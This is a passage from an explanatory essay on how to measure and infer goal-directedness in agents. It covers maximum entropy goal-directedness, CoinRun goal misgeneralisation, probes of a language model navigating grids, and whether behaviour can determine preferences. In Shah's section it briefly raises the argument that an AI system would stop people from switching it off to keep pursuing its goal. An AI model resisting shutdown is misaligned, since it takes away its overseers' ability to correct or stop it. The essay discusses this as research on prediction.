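The first logarithm measures how well the soft-optimal policy predicts each of the agent's actions, and the second measures how well a uniformly random policy predicts them. Taking the maximum selects the level of competence at which the soft-optimal policy predicts best.

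For the mouse that approaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best value is $\beta=\ln 2$, which reproduces its behaviour exactly. The average log probability is then

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$$

Chance gives $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two actions. Fitting $\beta$ is essential because a poorly chosen value lowers the score. With $\beta=1$, the 80 per cent mouse would score 0.17. With $\beta=2$, the planner would assign success a probability of 98 per cent, and the low probability it assigned to failure would bring the score down to −0.12, worse than chance.

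The mouse with the habit of turning left has the same MEG as the other mouse, 0.19. It gets the cheese as often, and the soft-optimal policy predicts both mice equally well. Yet the first test came out 440,000 to 1 in favour of the table for this mouse. The two results are compatible because, over 100 trials, the goal of getting cheese predicts the left-turning mouse far better than chance does, and a table that records its habit predicts it better still. A high MEG therefore shows that a goal helps predict behaviour, but not that it is the best description available.

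### Invariance, bounds and influence

Utility has no natural unit or zero point, so a sensible measure of goal-directedness should not change when someone rescales or shifts the utilities. MacDermott and colleagues prove that $U$ and $aU+b$ give every policy the same MEG for any $a$ other than 0. Since $a$ can be negative, a mouse that seeks the cheese and one that avoids it count as equally goal-directed. Older methods that fix $\beta$ in advance give results that depend on the scale. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, fixing $\beta$ at 1 gives an average log probability of −0.13, and doubling all the utilities raises it to −0.018, although the mouse and its preferences are the same. MEG avoids this problem because the best $\beta$ halves when the utilities double.

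They also prove that MEG is never negative, since $\beta=0$ is always available and predicts actions exactly as well as chance. Its maximum is $\ln|A|$ summed over all the decisions. A random policy scores 0, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, because a longer task can provide more evidence, so it makes little sense to compare the raw scores of a mouse in a small maze and a mouse in a large one.

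An agent also has zero MEG for any utility it cannot influence. If nothing the mouse does affects the weather, every policy has the same expected utility with respect to sunshine, so modelling the mouse as a planner that seeks sunshine does not help predict its actions.

A further theorem concerns means and ends. Suppose the mouse's movements affect how well fed it is tomorrow only by affecting whether it gets the cheese today. Then its MEG with respect to getting the cheese is at least as high as its MEG with respect to being well fed. If we give each outcome for the cheese the average utility of what follows from it, every policy keeps the same expected utility, so we can make any prediction from the nearer goal that we could make from the distant one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we therefore don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence that an agent has a long-term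 goal.

### Finding the best-fitting planner

The algorithm starts with a guess for $\beta$, plans backwards to find the soft-optimal policy and compares that policy's utility with the agent's. It raises $\beta$ if the agent does better, lowers it if the agent does worse, and stops when the two utilities are equal. The search can't get stuck at a false local maximum, so it finds the best value or, if the agent is optimal, keeps raising $\beta$ without limit. The researcher must be able to try other policies in the environment, so a record of behaviour alone is not enough.

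The algorithm uses the agent's policy only to calculate its expected utility, so nothing else about the agent's behaviour affects MEG for a known utility function. Two agents with the same expected utility get the same score, even if they take completely different routes and make different mistakes.

If the researcher doesn't know the utility function, the algorithm can search for one by adjusting the function's parameters along with $\beta$. MEG is then the highest score for any function in the class. The search may find a function that is good but not the best, so in practice it yields a lower bound on MEG.

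### Why an easy goal earns little evidence

Consider an environment without chance and a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't. If $p$ is the probability that random actions would achieve the goal, an agent that always achieves it has

$$\mathrm{MEG}=-\ln p$$

This follows from the definition, since the best soft-optimal policy makes all successful sequences of actions equally likely. In the open 10 by 10 grid, an agent that starts in one corner and has 18 moves to reach the opposite one must take one of the 48,620 shortest routes. There are about 69 billion sequences of 18 moves, so random moves succeed about once in 1.4 million attempts. The agent's MEG is 14.2 out of a possible 25.0, whichever of these routes it takes. If half of all random sequences achieved the goal, the MEG would be only 0.69, however many moves the agent made, because success that is likely by chance is weak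 evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step there is a 30 per cent chance that the wind blows it one extra square up. It receives +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. They made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four along the top row and the right-hand column, and computed MEG for an optimal policy each time. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function with the highest score, and the last column gives the average result over several runs.

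| Length of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward falls by more than half as the goal gets longer, although it rises slightly at the end. The score for the best utility found hardly changes. With a larger goal region, the optimal policy still heads for the nearest part of it, so it also does very well on a narrower goal that includes only those squares. The narrower goal is harder to achieve by accident and has a higher score, so the search picks it over the reward for which the policy was optimal. The search is also imperfect, since in the first row it failed to reach 37.8, the score of the actual reward.

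The other experiment kept the original goal and added mistakes. For the actual reward, the score fell from 37.8 to 2.4 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, and to 0.2 with $\varepsilon=0.5$. The first drop was large, even though the agent still chose well nine times out of ten, because mistakes next to a cliff lose a lot of utility and MEG depends only on the utility that the agent obtains. Presumably a much more random policy that was careful only where it mattered could have obtained as much. When the search could choose the utility function, the policy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ scored 26.1. Beyond $\varepsilon=0.6$ both scores were close to zero, so nearly random behaviour did not appear to serve any goal.

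### The choice of variables

Before computing MEG, a researcher has to decide what the agent's goal could be about, and the same behaviour can score differently depending on that choice. For example, a mouse always gets the cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the utility depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the MEG is 0.69. If the utility may depend only on where the mouse ends up, the MEG is 0, because the mouse ends up on each side half the time and no fixed preference for left or right predicts that better than chance. If the utility may depend on both the mouse's position and the cheese's, the MEG is again 0.69.

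For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise including the instruction among the variables when an agent acts on instructions. A robot that fetches whatever people ask for has no constant preference for any one object. They leave out the agent's own actions, because any policy without randomness could reach the maximum score if those were included. They also warn that a score can change when someone replaces a yes-or-no variable with a finer one, and conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides. A low score may mean only that the researcher has not thought of the right variable. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends the broader claim that whether a system such as a thermostat counts as an agent depends on the observer's choice of reference frame.

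Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. These cases seem to me only a minor problem for MEG. If every action has the same expected utility, the soft-optimal policy is uniform for every $\beta$, so the score is 0. That is the correct score for a measure of evidence, because nothing the mouse does in these cases could show what it wants.

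Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice is a harder case. Each mouse considers what the other will do when deciding where to go, and one might walk away from the cheese as a bluff. To compute MEG for one mouse, we must treat the other as part of the environment, with a fixed policy. This works if the other mouse's policy is in fact fixed. If it adapts to its rival, we need a theory of how each mouse reasons about the other, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become unmanageable. They conclude that a score describes the fit between a model and a system, not a property of the system alone. A measure of fit may be enough for someone choosing between descriptions.

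### Trying and being able

Since MEG for a known utility depends only on how much utility an agent obtains, it can't separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the MEG paper, has since raised this problem himself. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar measures largely equate goal-directedness with performance. Instead of extending MEG, they define a different measure:

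$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{agent}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R_{\text{able}}$ is the return the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. Imagine a mouse that can't see the cheese but can smell which side it is on, correctly 80 per cent of the time, and always goes to the side it smells. Its average utility is 0.6, the best it can do, so its GD is 1. A mouse with perfect sight that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time also has an average utility of 0.6, but it could have had 1, so its GD is 0.6. If we treat the cheese's position as the observation for both mice, each has a MEG of 0.19. We can distinguish the mice by MEG only if we know that the first one relies on smell and use the smell as its observation, which raises its MEG to 0.69.

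To estimate what an agent can do, Everitt and colleagues test it on the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with an error of about 10 per cent. They first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, then used its errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully during the whole task. Most of the eight models they tested in early 2025 built shorter towers than the simulation predicted, often because they took too few measurements. The method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts. A goal-directedness (GD) score above 1 means that the researchers have underestimated the agent's abilities.

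The distinction also affects how to read simpler measurements. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves in grids with those of an optimal policy. The model makes a smaller share of optimal moves in grids that are larger or have more obstacles, and its policy diverges further from the optimal one. We can't tell from the share of optimal moves alone whether the model is pursuing the goal less consistently in these grids or is just worse at finding the way.

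### Training a classifier to recognise goals

Both MEG and the test for devices require someone to propose goals or search for them. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead whether a policy looks like the product of optimisation for any reward at all. They generate some policies by choosing actions at random, and others by drawing a random reward function and finding a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is the ratio

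$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward, then optimise})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random actions})}=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the probability that $\pi$ came from a reward, if both origins were equally likely beforehand. Although every policy is optimal for some reward, a policy that is optimal for many rewards scores higher. Counting the rewards directly would take far too long, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on examples of both kinds and use its estimate of $q$. They also compare ordinary random rewards with *sparse* ones, which are zero almost everywhere, on the assumption that sparse rewards require more foresight and are simpler to specify.

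In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state forever. Policies derived from rewards did so less often and tended to pass through states with more exits. This fits the idea that an agent with a goal looks for a good state before staying in one. But the same clues failed to distinguish sparse rewards from ordinary ones.

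A test in Taxi, a simple game about picking up and delivering a passenger, raises doubts about what such a classifier learns. Xu and Rivera took policies they had trained to play the game and made them move somewhere else at random in about half of the states where they had stayed put. This should have made the policies worse at pursuing any goal, but the classifier rated the altered policies as more likely than the originals to have come from a reward. It may have learned to recognise movement, which often accompanies goals in the training examples. Xu and Rivera call the results of these tests inconclusive.

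They also fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every word fragment in each answer and others from only one, chosen at random, as a rough counterpart of sparse reward. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart from their internal activity, even for models that had trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models that had learned from ten fragments in between. This shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect on a model's internal activity. The effect is evidence about goals only if sparse training produces them, an assumption the experiment did not test.

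Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave recognisable traces of this kind, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. But this test used the raw weights of very simple networks, while Xu and Rivera used the activity of a large network as it processed text, so its failure is only weak evidence against their method.

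## Predicting what the agent does in new situations

MEG and the comparison with devices both score a goal on situations the agent meets, but people usually also want a goal to predict what the agent will do in new ones. An observer's table of action frequencies has no row for a situation nobody has seen the agent in, whereas a goal, together with an environment and a planner, gives a prediction there too. Since nobody has the complete policy of a mouse, this is probably the best reason for using goals, if the predictions are accurate.

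### Noughts and crosses with the rules reversed

Rohin Shah makes this kind of prediction the mark of a goal-directed agent. The argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* goes roughly as follows:

1. When we say that an agent is pursuing a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in circumstances that are new to it.
2. Two agents can act identically in all familiar circumstances and still act differently in new ones.
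3. An agent's behaviour in familiar circumstances therefore can't show whether it is goal-directed.
4. An agent is goal-directed if there is some goal for which working out the best way to achieve it predicts what the agent does in new circumstances.

Shah illustrates step 2 with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and the position, then searches the possible continuations for the best move. The other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the program with the table loses to any half-competent opponent.

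The searching program has an advantage because it receives the new rules as an input. A bigger table, with separate entries for each set of rules, would also pass this test and would fail only if someone invented a third game. Step 4 therefore needs a stated range of new circumstances, as well as the right goal. Under the old rules, "get three in a row before the opponent does" and "win by whatever rules apply" lead to the same moves. After the reversal, anyone who assumed the first goal would wrongly predict that the searching program will try to get three in a row and lose.

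Silly goals can also predict what an agent does in new situations. If an agent always chooses actions that begin with the letter A, the goal of choosing such actions predicts its behavior perfectly in any situation, so Shah has to exclude this goal separately. Such an agent may well search through its options, so he concludes that searching isn't enough to make an agent goal-directed. He doesn't think searching is necessary either, because many people are goal-directed without having a goal built into their brains that they use to choose actions.

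Shah points out that step 4 has two readings. We may predict an agent's behavior from its goal because we know too little about the agent to have a better model, or because such predictions are very accurate. The difference matters for the argument that an AI system would stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off. This is a prediction about a situation very different from any in which we have observed the system. If we are using the goal only because we have no better model, we should be much less confident in that prediction.

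### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of prediction into an experiment. On their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Write $p=0.75$ for the probability that their mouse on the ice lands on the side it chose, and $q=0.9$ for the probability that the cheese is on the right. The probability of getting the cheese is higher if the mouse goes right than if it goes left, by

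$$(2p-1)(2q-1)=0.5\times0.8=0.4$$

A mouse that seeks cheese should go right when this number is positive and left when it is negative. Changing either $q$ to 0.1 or $p$ to 0.25 makes it −0.4, so either change alone should send the mouse left. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, the two negative factors multiply to 0.4 again, and the mouse should keep going right. An observer who had seen only the single changes, and had concluded that the mouse switches sides whenever conditions change, would get this case wrong. Changing $q$ only to 0.6 leaves the number positive at 0.1, so a mouse that keeps going right after that change may still be seeking cheese.

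The method can also distinguish what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse lands. A mouse that wants only cheese then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. If it still responds, it presumably cares which square it is in.

This works only if the mouse knows about the change. The experimenter must keep each change in place over many trials and record what the mouse does only after it has learned the new odds. If the odds changed without warning for a single trial, the mouse would act on the old odds whatever its goal was, and the experimenter would learn nothing about that goal.

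Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but the proof assumes that agents always choose an option with the highest expected utility. With a real mouse, the experimenter would have to look for a change in how often it turns right, and decide how big a change counts. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter measures. If these include the mouse's position but not the cheese, the procedure identifies the position as the mouse's goal.

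A policy that stays fixed after training fails this test, but it may still produce sensible actions in unfamiliar environments if what the agent learned in training still applies there.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of whether a trained agent's goal carries over to new situations uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places. Getting the coin was the goal the reward specified, and it fitted everything the agents did in training. In the test levels, though, the agents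 generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. Shah wrote in 2018 that AI systems were particularly bad at generalising to new situations, but the CoinRun agents' skills generalised well, since they could still find their way through levels with the coin in an unfamiliar place. The description "it wants to reach the right-hand end" would have predicted their behaviour in both sets of levels. The experiment is therefore evidence against one goal description, but doesn't show that describing the agents by goals is a mistake.

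Langosco and colleagues use the test for agents and devices to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. They used hand-written rules to generate paths through a 20 by 20 grid instead of training an agent. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened to cross a memorised route.

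Another experiment with CoinRun shows how new situations can help to choose between goals. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, as expected if its goal was to go right. The training method also produces a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. So the part of the network that chose actions fit the goal of going right, the critic fit the goal of reaching the wall, and neither fit the goal of getting the coin.

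The same paper describes three other tasks in which agents were skilful but pursued an unintended goal.

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the upper right corner |
| A yellow line somewhere in a maze | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with two chests for every key | Two keys for every chest | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

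The reward in training was consistent with both seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so the test with the gem and the line has no right answer. Only the test showed which of the two the agent had learned to seek.

More varied training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. Agents in the maze needed more variety, and kept using location as a guide until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over quite a large region in the corner.

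*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that generalised to the correct goal in the game of that name after training only with coins on the right. The agent kept learning in the test levels, without reward information, so its success doesn't show that a policy fixed at the end of training would have done the same. The paper's standard agent did slightly better than expected for one that ignored the coin, but the paper suggests this may be only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

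### A language model in a grid

We can give a language model its goal as an instruction, so we know what it is supposed to pursue. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how well the instruction predicts the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. The model saw the whole of a grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from completely open to mazes with no circular routes. For each combination of size and obstacle density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

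*Per-action accuracy*, the share of moves that lie on a shortest route, fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Part of the drop in mazes would occur for any agent that makes mistakes, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid but only one is right in a maze. A random agent would therefore be right about half the time in an open grid and 25 per cent of the time in a maze. The goal still predicts the agent's moves in mazes much better than chance.

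The researchers also measured the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the model's action probabilities and those of an optimal policy. This is 0 if the two agree exactly and grows as they differ more. The divergence increased with grid size, obstacle density and distance to the goal. Their optimal policy chooses at random between equally good moves, so a model that always went left when left and up were equally good would diverge from it without ever making a mistake. The divergence is easier to interpret in mazes, where there are no ties.

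We can also use the goal to predict how well the agent does in altered grids. An agent that seeks the goal square should do equally well if we rotate the grid, reflect it, transpose it, or swap the start and the goal, because none of these changes affects the difficulty. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in performance after any of these changes. A table of moves from the original grids would have been useless in the altered ones.

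The model's instructions were enough to predict most of what it did, but not its tendency to pick up a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In other grids, where one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

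A wrong move may mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is mistaken about where things are. To find out which, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to read information from the network's internal activity. One kind of probe recovered a rough map of the grid, identifying about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but was much worse at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this map and compared them with the model's moves.

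| Side of the grid | Moves that were best on the true map | Moves that were best on the recovered map | Wrong moves that were best on the recovered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 57.9 per cent, and the researchers conclude that many of the errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but some wrong moves would match the recovered map by luck, particularly if it left out walls and so offered more than one best move. Overall, the recovered map predicted the model's moves less well than the true map did, at 82.5 per cent against 86.9. The researchers attribute this to the probe, because they had to reduce a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate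 positions, the recovered maps accounted for more of the moves than the true map did, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier to count a move as correct.

Probes also found signs of planning. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5 per cent of the time before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent over the same period. Using activity from before the reasoning, probes predicted five moves in a row 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. These results don't prove that the model uses the map. When the researchers replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else, the model's moves changed only if they did this in all layers at once.

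In 2025, Everitt and colleagues examined whether a language model's effort, rather than its goal, carries over to new tasks. They found that a model's goal-directedness, measured relative to its abilities, was fairly consistent across tasks. This could help predict how hard a model will try at an unfamiliar task, but we would still need to know what goal it was pursuing.

### What a policy reveals about its environment

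To predict behaviour from a goal, we also need to know what environment the agent believes it is in. For a sufficiently capable agent, we can in principle work this out from its policy, without any probes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

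Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ never changes. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, takes goals as input and chooses actions without randomness. A goal of *depth* $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

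Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate each probability just by giving the agent different goals and noting which actions it chooses. As restated by Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$\big|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(1-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

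The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose we could give instructions to the mouse on the ice, and put it back in the middle after each slide. We offer it two ways to succeed. It can begin by going left, and must then land on the right at most $k$ times in 20 attempts to go right. Or it can begin by going right, and must then land on the right more than $k$ times in 20 attempts. The mouse can't control how often it slips, so it does best by using its first move to choose the more likely outcome. With $p=0.75$, the probability of landing on the right at most 14 times is 0.38, and at most 15 times it is 0.59. A perfect mouse therefore begins by going right for every $k$ up to 14, and by going left from 15 onwards. We can infer that $p$ is about 15/20 from where the mouse switches, without observing any slides.

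These goals have a depth of 41, because the first move counts as one thing to bring about and each attempt counts as two. For a perfect mouse, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.10, or at most 0.03 with 200 attempts.

Cifuentes shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose we let the mouse choose between trying to land on the right four times in a row and trying to land on the left in a single attempt. With $p=0.75$, the probabilities of success are 0.32 and 0.25, so it chooses four in a row. If we ask for five in a row, the probability drops to 0.24, and it chooses the single attempt. From these two choices, we can infer that $p$ lies between 0.724 and 0.755. With bets of this kind, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals.

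Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is less than ½. An agent with $\delta=½$ could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two bets every time, so we could learn nothing from its choices.

More surprisingly, the theorem still holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has done so. There is also no penalty for taking a long time, so after placing its bet, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the required attempts. It only has to know which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might fail if speed mattered. This makes the extension less impressive, since an agent that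 has to find its way around usually relies on what it can observe and has limited time.

The theorem also depends on knowing how the agent acts for many different goals. If we know only that the mouse goes right when it wants cheese, we can conclude only that $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ isn't negative. The ice could be mostly reliable and the cheese mostly on the right, or the ice could be mostly unreliable and the cheese mostly on the left. So we may learn very little about the environment from a table of action probabilities for a single goal, but the tables for enough goals determine it almost completely.

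The agent "contains" a model in the sense that we can calculate one from its policy. The theorem doesn't show how the agent stores this information or whether any part of it resembles a map, which the probes were meant to find out. The grid experiments didn't test the theorem, since they covered only a few kinds of goal.

If we could recover such a model, we could combine it with a new goal to predict what the agent would do, including some of its mistakes. If someone changed the ice overnight, the mouse would place the same bets in the morning as it had the day before. We would recover the old value of $p$ from those bets, which is the value we should use to predict its next move.

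## Why behaviour does not settle which goal

Suppose three mice all go towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. One, the seeker, wants the cheese and usually chooses well. Another, the bungler, wants to avoid it but usually chooses badly. The third, the table-reader, has no goal and looks up its action probabilities in the two-row table.

| Mouse | Utility of getting the cheese | Planner |
|---|---|---|
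| Seeker | +1 | Favours the action with the higher expected utility |
| Bungler | −1 | Favours the action with the lower expected utility |
| Table-reader | 0 | Ignores utility and reads out the table |

No amount of watching can distinguish these mice, because they have the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, there is a planner with $p(R)=\pi$, because $p$ can simply return $\pi$ whatever the reward is. If we allow every possible planner, behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

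Any of the three descriptions can predict where the mouse will go, but we need to know which one is right if we want to help the mouse. Suppose we must either give it the cheese or take the cheese away. The bungler ends up 2 units of utility worse off than it could have been if we give it the cheese, and so does the seeker if we take the cheese away. If we toss a coin, the mouse loses 1 unit on average in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that we can't be sure of doing better than this if we know nothing about the reward, because whatever we do, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

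*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. New data never change the relative probability of the theories, but this doesn't matter in practice because we can use either one to make predictions. The relative probability of the seeker and the bungler matters once we act on the mouse's behalf.

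### Whether simplicity helps

The bungler seems far-fetched, and we might hope to exclude it by counting bits, as we did with trivial goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this isn't enough to find out what a person wants:

1. Any program that contains a planner and a reward can produce the policy by running one on the other. No planner and reward that fit the policy can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
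2. A few extra symbols turn a program for the policy into a made-up pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards together with a reward of zero. Another such pair combines a planner that looks only one step ahead with the reward that pays for the policy's own actions. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as any that fit.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward gives a pair with the opposite goal, and this also takes only a few symbols.
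4. The pair that we would accept as a reasonable account of the person's desires and biases is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs that fit.
5. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the made-up pairs over the reasonable one, and barely distinguishes the reasonable one from its opposite.

Steps 1 to 3 hold in any programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. They are consistent with our finding that a trivial, made-up goal is no shorter than the policy it came from, and a real goal might be no shorter either.

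The mazes show how step 4 could fail. For 100 mazes whose maps the reader already has, describing the moves took about 2,660 bits with the planner and the exits, and 19,800 bits with a table of moves. The shortest program for these moves is presumably the planner with the exits. A made-up pair would have to contain that whole program, plus a few symbols to make it ignore its goal, so it would be slightly longer than the true pair.

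If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a description only ten bits longer makes the bungler about a thousand times less likely than the seeker. But the seeker's advantage depends on the language. In a language with a built-in command for finding the smallest number but none for finding the largest, the bungler might be simpler, and no observation of the mouse could correct this.

Armstrong and Mindermann call step 4 a conjecture and give several reasons for it. One is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner has to contain such details, but so does the policy, because it has to give the probability of each price that people might pay. The intricacy of biases therefore makes both complex,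 but it doesn't show that either is more complex than the other.

The argument from human judgement is better. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change their mind when someone presents the question differently. We therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether paying more for the chocolate was a mistake, which belongs in the planner, or a preference, which belongs in the reward. If many ways of dividing the behaviour between planner and reward are about equally short to describe, the one we would accept would be the shortest only by coincidence.

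They also point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. I don't give this much weight, because nobody has searched by writing out complete programs and comparing their lengths. The argument as a whole shows that there are always wrong pairs almost as simple as the right one, but it doesn't prove that simplicity leads to the wrong goal.

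Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising running time doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the complexity of the reward still allows the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the pair whose planner looks a single step ahead. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because a made-up pair could store half of the policy in each.

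### Reward shaping

Even if we know that an agent plans perfectly, its behaviour doesn't determine its reward function. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number obviously makes no difference to the best policy. Reward shaping is a less obvious change that also makes no difference, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) credits the method to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. We choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its *potential*, and change the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

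$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent now gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. When it enters $s'$ it gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and one step later it loses $\Phi(s')$, which discounting has by then reduced to $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so the two cancel. If the potentials are bounded, only the loss of $\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state $s_0$ remains in the long run. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the potential as credit assigned to a state, which every policy starting there loses in full. Since all policies lose the same amount, the same policy remains best.

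We can check this with a mouse that can only be in its nest or at the cheese. At each step it either stays or goes to the other place. It gets a reward of 1 if the step ends at the cheese and 0 if it ends in the nest. We set $\gamma=\frac12$ and give the nest a potential of 0 and the cheese a potential of 4. The value of a move is the return from making it and acting optimally afterwards.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value | Shaped value |
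|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the nest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay at the cheese | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Return to the nest | 0 | −4 | 1 | −3 |

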